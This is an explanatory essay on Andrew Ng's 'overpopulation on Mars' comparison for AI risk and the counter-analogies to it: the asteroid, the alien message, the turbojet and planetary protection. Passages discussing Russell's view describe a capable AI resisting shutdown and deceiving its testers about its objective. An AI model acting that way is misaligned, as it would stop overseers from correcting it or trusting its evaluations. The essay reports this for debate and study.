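# Andrew Ng's "overpopulation on Mars" analogy for AI risk and the replies to it

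## What did Andrew Ng say about Mars, and what was he answering?

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) "turning evil" to overpopulation on Mars. He said that either might become a real problem centuries from now, and that he saw nothing useful to do about either today. He kept using versions of the comparison until at least 2017. It became a common way to express the view that work on the dangers of very capable AI can wait. People who disagreed answered with their own comparisons, including an asteroid on course for Earth and a message from approaching aliens.

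Ng was himself an AI researcher. He was born in London and, according to MIT Technology Review, raised in Hong Kong and Singapore. He taught computer science at Stanford University, led the Google Brain project, co-founded the online-course company Coursera and joined Baidu in May 2014. He specialised in deep learning, the method of training large layered networks of simple mathematical functions on many examples. That method produced most of the AI progress that newspapers were covering in 2015, and Ng was one of a small number of researchers who had made it work at scale.

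### The alarm of 2014 and early 2015

Interviewers kept asking Ng about a public worry that was less than a year old. In the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if people built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom worried that its makers might give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant, and that it would then pursue that goal too competently for anyone to stop it. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom counted failure at alignment as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. His argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious, which matters for what Ng later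 said.

Famous people brought the subject to a far larger audience. Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Emerj, a publisher on the AI business, dates that message to 2 August and another warning, at a *Vanity Fair* event, to 6 October. Later in October, Musk likened building AI to summoning a demon. In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He argued that because people evolve slowly, they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, quotes these words in a chapter on such forecasts and notes that his former colleague Kevin Warwick had made a very similar prediction in a 1997 book. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in January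 2015.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for research to keep AI reliable and beneficial. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists people from the field itself among the signatories, including Thomas Dietterich, president of the main AI society, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, and the founders of Google DeepMind. Much of the press nonetheless reported the letter as an expression of alarm. A contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, malachiorion (2015), complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that reporters were getting it wrong on purpose.

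So by February 2015, AI researchers had seen both a measured request for research, signed by respected colleagues, and a run of headlines about machines destroying mankind. Ng's references to evil robots suggest that he mostly had the headlines in mind.

### Before Mars

Ng had given his opinion of AI risk at least once before he used the Mars analogy. Caleb Garling spoke to him as he came off stage at a deep-learning conference in San Francisco and followed up by email, asking whether he saw AI as a potential threat. Ng's reply appears in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), which the magazine Backchannel published on 2 February. Ng wrote that fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown. Software was gaining intelligence, he said, but it did not follow that it was about to become sentient. He called the talk of killer robots "an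 unnecessary distraction" from the effect of machines on employment.

The interview already contains most of Ng's later position, including whom he was arguing against. It also shows why he doubted that the technology would run out of control. He told Garling that deep learning was very good at one thing, learning to map an input to an output, such as a photograph to a caption or a recording to text, but that learning concepts was going to be hard. He also said that an artificial "neuron" captures only a minuscule fraction of what a biological one does, and that even biological neurons were not well understood.

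### The remark and its versions

Ng's earliest known use of the Mars comparison was in a late February 2015 interview with the American news site Fusion, which is still online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The page is undated, but the robotics site Robohub posted a notice of the piece, also titled *The case against killer robots* (2015), on 27 February. Ng may well have used the comparison earlier in talks or conversation.

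When Fusion's interviewer brought up Musk and Hawking, Ng said, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." The interviewer then asked him to project progress in algorithms and computer speed forty years ahead and say whether there would be sentient AI. Ng replied that human-level AI would need algorithms and ideas significantly different from the existing ones. He gave the example of programs that translated English into Chinese. They had processed nearly all the parallel text that exists in the two languages, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in some very different way. The interviewer pointed out that this did not answer the question about forty years.

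Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He imagined that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars, that it might be crowded and polluted with people dying there, and that somebody might ask how anyone could fail to care about them. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that some AI system might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, adding "I don't know", but that this was too far away for him to see how to work on it productively.

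Three weeks later he repeated the line at a much bigger event, the chip maker Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference in Silicon Valley. (GPUs are graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train deep-learning systems.) The abstract announcing his talk, reprinted in JetsonHacks' *GTC 2015 Keynotes* (2015), said that people had linked deep learning to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots" and that the talk would separate hype from reality. During the conference's opening keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, asked Musk about his comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and a demon. Musk replied, according to SlashGear's *We Don't Have To Worry About Autonomous Cars* (2015), that his warning had not been about self-driving cars.

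Ng spoke on Thursday 19 March. According to Nvidia's *Riding the AI Rocket* (2015), he said that "maybe in hundreds of years" technology might reach a point where "there could be a chance of evil killer robots". He said he did not work on stopping AI from "going evil" for the same reason he did not work on "solving the problem of overpopulation on the planet Mars". This account comes from the blog of Nvidia, which hosted the speech and sold chips to AI developers, but it closely matches what Fusion had printed.

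In the same speech, Ng used a second space-travel comparison to describe the speed of progress. He compared machine learning to a rocket, with fast computers as the engine and huge quantities of data as the fuel. He told Fortune (2015) that September that a big engine with little fuel will not reach orbit, that a small engine with plenty of fuel will not leave the ground, and that for ten years the supply of fuel had outpaced the engines. Ng thus expected rapid progress but thought the danger was distant. These views are consistent only if the progress was not leading toward what people feared, which is what he believed about the methods of the day.

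*Wired* published Ng's Mars line in May 2015. In early 2016 he worded it differently when he answered the question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* on Quora: "Worrying about AI evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on the ..." He added that people had not even landed there yet. He argued that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The supply of labelled data limits this method, and he saw no realistic path from it to a threat to humanity. He found other methods exciting, especially unsupervised learning, because it needs no labels. He wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough, but nobody could predict when one would come.

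That last admission weakens the comparison. A researcher who cannot predict when the next breakthrough will come can still think it unlikely to come soon, but he has less reason to treat it as being as remote as overpopulation on Mars. This may be why the Quora answer gives no estimate in years.

Ng repeated the analogy on 9 March 2016 at Structure Data, a conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes its shortest form: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng conceded that robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about, though nothing that existed came close. He said he did not object to a committee studying the matter, "but I don't want to be on it". The evening before, a Google program had beaten a leading human player at the board game Go. Higginbotham cites that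 program as an example of the newer kinds of learning that should prove more powerful than supervised learning.

Early in 2017, Ng spoke at Stanford's business school. Lynch (2017), writing for the school on 11 March, quotes him as saying that fear of "evil AI killer robots" was "a little bit like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars". He saw no clear path to sentient AI and thought it might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it happened at all. He resigned from Baidu later in March, as Robohub's *Baidu loses A.I. star Andrew Ng* (2017) reported.

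Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) give another wording in *AI's Promise and Risks*. They quote Ng as making the usual reference to Mars and then saying of killer robots that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", but they do not say where or when he said it.

| Date and occasion | What Ng set beside overpopulation on Mars | How far off | Why leave it alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
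| Late February 2015, Fusion interview | AI "turning evil" | Hundreds of years, maybe thousands | No productive way to work on it now | Splinter |
| 19 March 2015, Nvidia's conference | AI "going evil" | "Maybe in hundreds of years" | It distracts from the effect on labour | NVIDIA |
| Early 2016, Quora | "AI evil superintelligence" | No figure | No realistic path to it; resources go to a "phantom" | Ng |
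| 9 March 2016, Structure Data | "Killer robots" | "Some day" | Present robots are not close | Higginbotham |
| Early 2017, Stanford | "Evil AI killer robots" | Hundreds or thousands of years, if ever | No clear path to sentience | Lynch |
| By November 2017, occasion unknown | "Killer robots" | No figure | There will be "plenty of time" | Blumenthal and colleagues |

The fear Ng dismisses varies between versions of the analogy. "Evil superintelligence" uses Bostrom's noun, "killer robots" comes from films, and in several versions Ng denies that software will become conscious. None of these is quite the danger in Bostrom's book, where a system with no feelings or ill will does harm by pursuing the wrong goal well. Ng could be right to doubt that AI will become sentient, and that danger would remain. His doubt about human-level AI, which he supported with the translation example, bears on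 it much more directly.

Ng also changed the verb. In the Fusion interview and in the speech at Nvidia's conference, he talked about what he himself worked on. From 2016 the sentence began with "worrying", which turned a remark about his own priorities into a judgement on everybody else's. He went furthest in the Quora answer, where he claimed that the fear was already causing policy makers to misallocate resources but gave no example of a policy or a budget. At Structure Data, perhaps two months later, he was again talking about his own choices when he declined a seat on the committee.

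The reasons also differ. If no productive work is possible now, nobody can make headway on the problem until more is known about the machines in question. The claim that there will be plenty of time means that the years between the first clear signs of danger and its arrival will be enough to find a remedy. A person may hold either opinion without the other. In the Fusion interview, his fullest statement, Ng argued that no productive work is possible yet because the problem is too distant. The line that people remembered from 2017 rests instead on there being plenty of time.

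### What he thought deserved the worry

In nearly every version, Ng went straight on to jobs. In the email to Garling he called the challenge to labour the biggest problem that technology had posed for centuries, and mentioned the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose work self-driving vehicles might affect. He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At Nvidia's conference he wanted universities, industry and government to discuss labour "rather than being distracted by evil killer robots".

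Ng's proposals became more specific over time. On Quora he wrote that people who create AI should take responsibility for the problems they cause, and he hoped that free online courses would be part of the remedy. He had an interest in that answer as a co-founder of Coursera. By Structure Data he expected job losses "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, with the government paying people a living wage. He doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better, an idea he still favoured at Stanford in 2017. Between those two appearances, in January 2017, he spoke with a *Fortune* journalist at the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. The journalist's column on the event was titled *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (Lashinsky, 2017).

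Ng made the connection most sharply at Stanford, where he said that the hype about evil AI served to whitewash job displacement and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. The Mars comparison implies only that working on the problem is pointless. At Stanford he also claimed that talk of killer robots does harm, because it draws attention from people who will lose their livelihoods. Whether one public worry crowds out another in this way is an empirical question, and he offered no evidence on it in any of these statements. There is little reason to doubt his sincerity about jobs, since he often raised the subject when journalists had asked him about something else.

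### How the line travelled

People who took AI risk seriously noticed the remark within days. In March 2015, a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of them wrote, shared the Fusion passages in a post titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (OphilaDros, 2015). "UFAI" is the forum's abbreviation for "unfriendly AI", a system whose goals conflict with human welfare. The title originally said "disses", but the poster softened the verb after readers objected.

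One commenter argued that Ng had not dismissed the problem but had said he did not know how to work on it productively, which seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into it. The poster replied that the Mars comparison was dismissive, because working on overpopulation there would be absurd and the comparison made worrying about AI look ridiculous too. A third participant said that Ng rejected the Hollywood picture of the danger and the idea that it was imminent, but that it was unclear whether he thought high intelligence could go with any goal at all, which this commenter considered a real point of contention among experts. Others responded to the word "evil", writing that AI systems do not turn evil, though their programming can depart from what the programmers value. OphilaDros thought the interview mattered mainly for public relations, because it might push the subject slightly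 back towards being a "weird problem" for weird people.

From there the sentence began to circulate without its context, and sometimes without its author. The writer Sam Harris quoted it in a 2016 TED talk, credited it only to a researcher, and then argued against it. Blumenthal and colleagues contrasted it with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. But such weapons need neither superintelligence nor sentience, and Ng is not talking about arms control in any of the dated versions. The only link between the quotation and the letter may be that "killer robots" is the popular name for both kinds of machine.

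The line's most lasting appearance is in *Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark sorts opinion about advanced AI into camps. One camp, which holds the "techno-skeptic position", thinks superhuman AI is so hard to build that it will not arrive for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly. In a sentence that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, Tegmark says Ng had "eloquently articulated" this position. He then quotes Ng on "fearing a rise of killer robots", which has the same sense as the versions in the table but matches none of them word for word.

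The label only partly fits the Ng of 2015. He was sceptical about one possible end point of AI development but enthusiastic about nearly all the progress towards it. His best-developed reason for not working on the danger was that he could not see what the work would involve. He has kept to his general view since, telling a United States Senate forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that AI had many beneficial uses and that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped".

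## What argument does the comparison make, and is Mars the right comparison?

Nobody disputes Ng's premise that working on overpopulation on Mars today would be a waste of time. Whether working on AI risk in 2015 was also a waste depends on why the Mars work would be wasted and whether the same reason applies to AI.

### How an argument from analogy works

The philosopher Paul Bartha describes the usual form of arguments by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). One case, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source also has a further feature, and the conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or something like it. In Ng's analogy, the source is a crowded Mars, the target is dangerous AI, and the further feature is that work on the problem now would achieve nothing.

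Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are similar. So Ng's analogy can hold even though a planet is nothing like a computer program. To object to it, a critic has to show that whatever makes early work useless in the Mars case is missing in the AI case.

One of Bartha's examples also concerns the planets. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected this argument because people knew so little about the properties of planets that might matter. Reid's similarities were real, but they give his conclusion little support unless they are the ones that allow a planet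 to support life.

Bartha therefore begins with the source alone. It must contain a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the features the two cases share and the feature the argument carries over. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no "critical disanalogy", meaning a difference in a feature the connection depends on.

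Ng's comparison runs into difficulty because work on Martian overpopulation would be pointless today for several reasons, and AI may share only some of them. The problem is centuries away, if it ever comes. Nobody knows how a Martian city would feed or govern itself. Nobody is trying to send the billions of people it would take to crowd the planet. And a colony that grew too fast would have decades to notice and respond. Any one of these reasons might be enough. Since all of them hold, listeners can agree that the work would be pointless without having to say which reason persuaded them.

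Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. One of the textbook guidelines Bartha lists is that an analogy supports a weak conclusion more easily than a strong one. Ng's statement to Fusion that he himself saw no productive way to work on the problem therefore needed less support than his later line about "worrying", which applied to everybody.

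### Ng's argument, premise by premise

Ng never laid the argument out in steps, but the Fusion interview, which Splinter carries, and his later remarks supply four premises:

1. The danger is remote, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away.
2. Steps that must come first have not happened. People have not landed on Mars, and human-level AI would need algorithms and ideas significantly different from those of 2015.
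3. Until those steps happen, nobody knows what to work on.
4. Effort that people spend on the danger now comes at the expense of present problems, above all the loss of jobs.

The conclusion is that people should leave the danger alone for now.

Distance in time cannot support this conclusion by itself, because some dangers take a long time to prepare for. UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes this point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years.

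The missing steps are weak evidence for the argument's claim that the danger is remote, because a missing idea might turn up next year, and Ng himself granted on Quora that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. They are much better evidence for its other claim, that nobody knows what to work on, because researchers can't study the machine while an idea essential to it is missing.

The premise about cost has little force until we know whether there is productive work to do. If there is none, any effort is too much, but otherwise the cost has to be weighed against the benefit, and a few dozen researchers cost very little. Yann LeCun, the deep-learning researcher who signed the open letter of January 2015, has since suggested another kind of harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed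 because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If so, the harm comes from alarming talk and not from quiet work on alignment, but Ng's conclusion was about work as well as worry.

The remaining claim is that nobody knows what to work on, and Ng's argument is strongest when it rests on this claim alone. Even if human-level AI were thirty years away rather than centuries, a researcher who started today would have nothing to examine if it will run on undiscovered principles. He might spend a career trying to make safe a kind of machine that nobody ends up building. The Mars comparison illustrates this well. A planner who wanted to prevent overcrowding there would need to know how much food a Martian greenhouse yields, how many children the settlers have, who controls immigration and what a passage back to Earth costs. He could guess, but he could not check his guesses against anything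 observable today.

Ng's own version was slightly different, since he attributed his ignorance to how far off the problem is. Attributing it to the missing ideas is more convincing, because the argument then holds whatever the date turns out to be.

One piece of useful work that does not depend on the missing ideas would be enough to refute the argument in this form. Ng said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, but the argument requires that nobody else could either. A leading researcher's opinion is some evidence about what others could do, but Ng had not spent years looking for a way to make progress, and a few people had. A subject with no well-formed problems may also need somebody to formulate them, which is work too, though it is slow and much of it fails.

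### Is it imminent, is it Hollywood, and whose goals would it have?

Ng's remark combines three separate disputes. A LessWrong commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* called them imminence, Hollywood and "orthogonality" (whether a very capable AI would share human goals), and found Ng clear on two of them and unclear on the other.

The last term comes from Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car: making it a better driver does not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by seventeen. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence will not by itself bring a machine's goals into line with ours, so somebody has to do that separately.

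Ng had a clear answer on Hollywood, but none of his four premises depends on it. He disagreed with his critics less than he seemed to about how soon the danger might arrive. A second commenter named LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Ng as the most outspoken sceptics, and thought they were mostly arguing that the danger was not close. Someone replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, held that nobody should be confident of having all the time they need, and did not claim that human-level AI would come soon. Ng would have contradicted MIRI only if he had been confident in his estimate of centuries, and when he gave it he added that he didn't know.

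Ng left the question about goals open, and LeCun and Russell flatly disagree on it. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that being intelligent does not correlate with wanting to take over. In his view, the wish to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and orangutans are smart without having it. Russell argues that a machine needs no such wish in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an extract from his book that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in October 2019. He reasons that a machine with almost any objective will fail to reach it if someone switches the machine off, so a capable enough machine will act to prevent that, even without a survival instinct or ill will. LeCun's point about orangutans does not answer this argument, because it concerns what a creature wants for its own sake, while Russell is describing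 what a machine would do as a means to something else.

The commenter who separated the three questions added that none of them addresses Ng's short objection that he did not see a fruitful open problem. This is right, because someone could believe that human-level AI was twenty years away, ignore the films, accept the orthogonality thesis, and still not know what to work on.

### Russell's objections to Mars

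Russell objects to the choice of Mars itself. He calls the analogy "convenient" because the risk it describes is far in the future and easily managed, and because people are very unlikely even to try moving billions of humans to Mars. He adds that Ng later "upgraded" the comparison from Mars to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, which makes the trip less likely still. By contrast, Russell writes, the AI field had always been trying to create human-level or superhuman AI, with little or no thought about what would follow. He put investment at tens of billions of dollars a year and wrote that more money had gone into AI in the previous five years than in its entire earlier history.

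SpaceX slightly complicates the comparison, because its declared aim is to settle Mars. The rocket company is run by Musk, whose warnings had prompted the Fusion question. But a settlement would not make Mars overpopulated, and nobody was spending money on the problem of overpopulation there.

Russell's objection removes one reason why work on Martian overpopulation is silly, but that reason is not among Ng's four premises. Ng could also answer that the money was paying for better supervised learning, from which he saw no path to danger, and not for progress towards human-level AI. Russell partly agrees with him, since he too writes that superhuman machines require several breakthroughs and that success in the next few years is quite unlikely. His objection matters because it concerns the search for those breakthroughs. Nobody is looking for a way to move billions of people to Mars, whereas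 thousands of well-funded people are looking for the next idea in AI, and Ng told his Quora readers that everyone in the field was hoping to find it.

Russell then offers what he considers a better comparison, in which all of humanity prepares to emigrate to Mars and nobody has given any thought to air, water or food. The migration stands for building superhuman AI, and the missing air stands for the lack of any method of keeping such a system's goals in line with human ones. This version corrects Ng's on who causes the danger. Nobody in 2015 was doing anything to overpopulate Mars, whereas Russell's travellers endanger themselves by continuing a project already under way.

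Bartha's conditions also apply to Russell's comparison, which has weaknesses of its own. The plan he describes is foolish because everyone knows that people need air, and because the whole species would be on Mars when the mistake came to light. A sceptic can question whether either point holds for AI. People certainly need air, but they need a solution to alignment only if capable machines would otherwise pursue harmful goals, which LeCun denies. And companies release AI systems one after another, so people may learn from an early failure, while Russell's migrants all leave together. Like Ng, Russell chose a scenario with an obvious verdict, in his case by building the danger into it.

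His remaining point about Mars, which is half a joke, appears in the book but not in the magazine extract. He writes that, taken literally, landing even one person on Mars would be overpopulation, because the planet's carrying capacity (the number of people it can sustain unaided) is zero. The groups that plan to send a handful of people there are therefore already worrying about overpopulation, "which is why they are developing life-support systems".

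This reply is a play on words, since Ng obviously meant a city with too many people in it, but it does expose a weakness in the claim that nobody knows what to work on. The number of people a Martian colony can hold will depend on how well it recycles air and water and grows food, and engineers can study all of that for a crew of six. A remote problem may have a closely related one that people can work on now, and some of what they learn may carry over. Not all of it will, since engineers who build a machine to recycle water for six astronauts learn nothing about how a city of a million would decide who may have children. The reply doesn't settle whether the faults of existing AI systems are closely related to the faults to fear in a superintelligence.

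### Life support and jet engines

A defender of Ng could use Russell's example of life-support systems to argue that safety is an ordinary part of good engineering. Engineers design the air supply along with the spacecraft, because a spacecraft that kills its crew is useless. Nobody founded an institute for preventing suffocation on Mars decades before there were rockets. On this view, people who work on AI safety too early have no design to work from.

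LeCun has made this argument with aircraft, though not in defense of Ng. He made it in Paris on 13 June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist and opposed proposals to license the training of very large AI models. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports him as saying that asking about AI safety today is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet engine, which did not yet exist. A turbojet sounds frightening when first described, but careful engineering made it one of the most reliable machines in the world, and nobody in 1930 could have imagined crossing an ocean in complete safety at close to the speed of sound. TechSpot, citing the BBC, quotes him directly comparing human-level AI to the uninvented engine.

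Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he first ran one. Someone with Whittle's drawings could have named a few hazards, such as a turbine blade breaking at high speed, but could hardly have fixed them without an engine to test. So the early patent does little to weaken LeCun's argument.

LeCun's turbojet comparison makes Ng's claim about productive work with a better example. Turbojets exist, and their history shows how engineers made them safe, whereas a crowded Mars is imaginary. The comparison also doesn't depend on the risk being far off. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) quotes a half-serious Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk at least "another few decades" away, much sooner than Ng's hundreds of years. LeCun wrote there that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering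 mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which discusses the limits of current methods, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in all domains.

Russell agrees that safety belongs in the design. If the task were to take a finished machine of great intelligence and work out how to control it, he writes, "we would be toast". The two disagree about whether safety will come as a matter of course, as it did with aircraft, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will.

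LeCun compares AI to aircraft, which he told TIME took decades of fine tuning to make safe. The magazine's editors inserted a note saying that this trial and error had cost thousands of passengers their lives. Trial and error works if people survive the errors and can investigate them. LeCun answers that nobody would put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that people will likewise test powerful AI in closed environments before they release it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also expects a gradual approach. Bruce Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes his prediction that long before any dangerous superintelligence there will be less intelligent machines that are merely belligerent, and before those some that are just annoying. Schneier, a security specialist, concludes that people will see new security risks coming well in advance.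 If they are right, the early failures will be small and people will be able to learn from them.

A jet engine, however, does not respond to the people who test it. Russell argues in his discussion of the off switch that a sufficiently capable machine would, and he adds in his book that its best plan might include deceiving them about its objective until it had gained enough time. Passing a test would then be poor evidence of what such a machine does after release. In a similar dispute in the LessWrong thread, one commenter pointed out that fire burnt people from the beginning and that nobody concluded they must stop using it until they had proved it safe. Another replied that fire doesn't improve its own functioning, and that people on a planet covered in dry forest would be right to take extraordinary care. Russell and the second commenter each allege what Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.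 Neither proves that AI will behave as he or she describes, but each identifies the feature on which the comparison with an older technology depends.

Commercial incentives may differ as well. A spacecraft without air fails at once and publicly, so its builders cannot avoid the problem, but an AI system with a slightly wrong objective may work well enough to sell. Russell's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which typically maximises the chance that a user will click. He argues that it does this partly by making users easier to predict, and that their views become more extreme in the process. He also links this to the resurgence of fascism, a claim the example falls far short of supporting. But his argument depends only on the more modest point that a company can profit for years from a system whose objective is not quite what its users would want.

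LeCun's comparison is hardest to reconcile with his own proposal. He told TIME that the safety of superintelligent AI is a problem that engineers "haven't even begun to solve" because they lack a good design for such a system. He then said that he had thought about it for years and saw a way to do it. He proposed hard-wiring certain objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them, and said that writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. Russell's earlier work contains a reply. He mainly objects that the usual approach to AI requires people to specify an objective completely and correctly, which he thinks they cannot do, and he would have machines remain uncertain about what people want. Either or both of them may be wrong, but they disagree about a definite technical question, how to give goals to a machine that nobody has built.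 LeCun evidently found it possible to think about the answer in advance, which does not fit well with the idea that such work must wait until the machine exists.

### Mars before the landings

People did useful work on a problem of Mars exploration before any spacecraft had reached the planet's surface, a counterexample that nobody in the exchange seems to have used. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, recommended keeping the chance that a planetary lander would carry even one living organism below one in ten thousand. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty required states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds when exploring them. The first spacecraft to reach the surface of Mars, two Soviet probes, arrived at the end of 1971.

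They could do so without knowing what a successful Mars lander would look like, because they knew that microbes might survive the journey, that heat kills them, and that nobody could collect them again once they had spread. If something similarly general is true of advanced AI, whatever algorithms it uses, work on alignment could begin before those algorithms exist. Russell proposes one such generalization, that a machine of any design will do harm if it pursues a badly chosen objective with enough skill.

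The example has limits that favour Ng. Soviet engineers had been trying to send probes to Mars since 1960, so the scientists were planning for a danger a few years away. They could also borrow long-used sterilisation methods from medicine. The contamination rules show that some early work on Mars was useful, but they are not a precedent for work on a problem that is centuries away.

They also concern a different kind of problem from Ng's. Overpopulation builds up over generations, and a colony can respond by admitting fewer people, but one careless landing might contaminate a planet permanently. AI risk is more like contamination if a misaligned superintelligence would resist correction, as Russell expects. It is more like overpopulation if cruder machines cause trouble first and people learn from them, as Brooks predicts.

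## Is a danger fifty years away too far off to work on?

The best-known replies to Ng accept that superintelligence may be decades away. Russell thought that people probably had decades to plan for it, as he wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). Sam Harris was willing to suppose that it was fifty or a hundred years away. Both denied that this was a reason to wait, and they used two stories to explain why, one about an asteroid and one about aliens.

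### The asteroid

In *Human Compatible* and the magazine extract from it, Russell imagines that astronomers have detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after the book came out. He writes that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, and that there would be a worldwide emergency project, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

He argues that when to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution takes. Ng had estimated only when it will arrive. If people need sixty years to find a remedy and put it in place, a danger fifty years away is already too close.

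Russell had been using the asteroid example for at least three years by then. The earliest known use is in the slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, the talk that opened MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, a series of AI safety meetings in Berkeley. The programme dates the talk to 27 May 2016. Russell listed common reasons for ignoring the risk, with a short answer under each. Under "It's too soon to worry about it" he wrote, "2066 asteroid collision: when exactly do we worry?" Russell (2017) showed almost the same list in *Provably Beneficial AI* the following January and kept the year 2066. In the book he changed the year to 2069, which put the asteroid fifty years away again.

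On both sets of slides, he followed the asteroid question by asking when people should have started to worry about climate change. He gave no answer there. Climate change may be the better comparison with AI, since it didn't arrive on a single date and people were causing it themselves.

In the talks, Russell treated "too soon" and the Mars line as separate objections, and he answered the second with his analogy of a badly planned migration. In 2019 he combined the two and called distance in time "the gist" of Ng's assertion. That is a fair reading of the sentence most people remembered, but it leaves out what Ng told Fusion about not seeing how to work on the problem productively. The asteroid story doesn't answer that objection, because everyone can think of something for an emergency asteroid project to do.

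### The message from the aliens

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek told the story about aliens almost ten months before Ng's Fusion interview appeared, in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. Prompted by a new Hollywood film, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. People presumably would not just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, they wrote, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. They ended by urging everyone to ask what they could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome.

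The alien message began as a complaint that hardly anyone was paying attention, not as an answer to Ng. Russell turned it into a joke, which he set out as an exchange of emails in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides. The aliens warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. He told the joke again in *Human Compatible*. In 2023, after more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told TIME that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of March.

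In the same profile Russell described the problem as a race between developing general-purpose AI and figuring out how to make it safe, and said he now thought it much more likely that the AI would come first. His argument is the same as the one about the asteroid, except that it has no fixed date.

### Harris and the time horizon

Harris used the alien message and the Mars line together in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, his talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. He quoted the Mars line as being about "AI safety", while the dated versions are about evil AI or killer robots. His wording makes Ng seem to dismiss a whole field of research. Harris called the line the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it".

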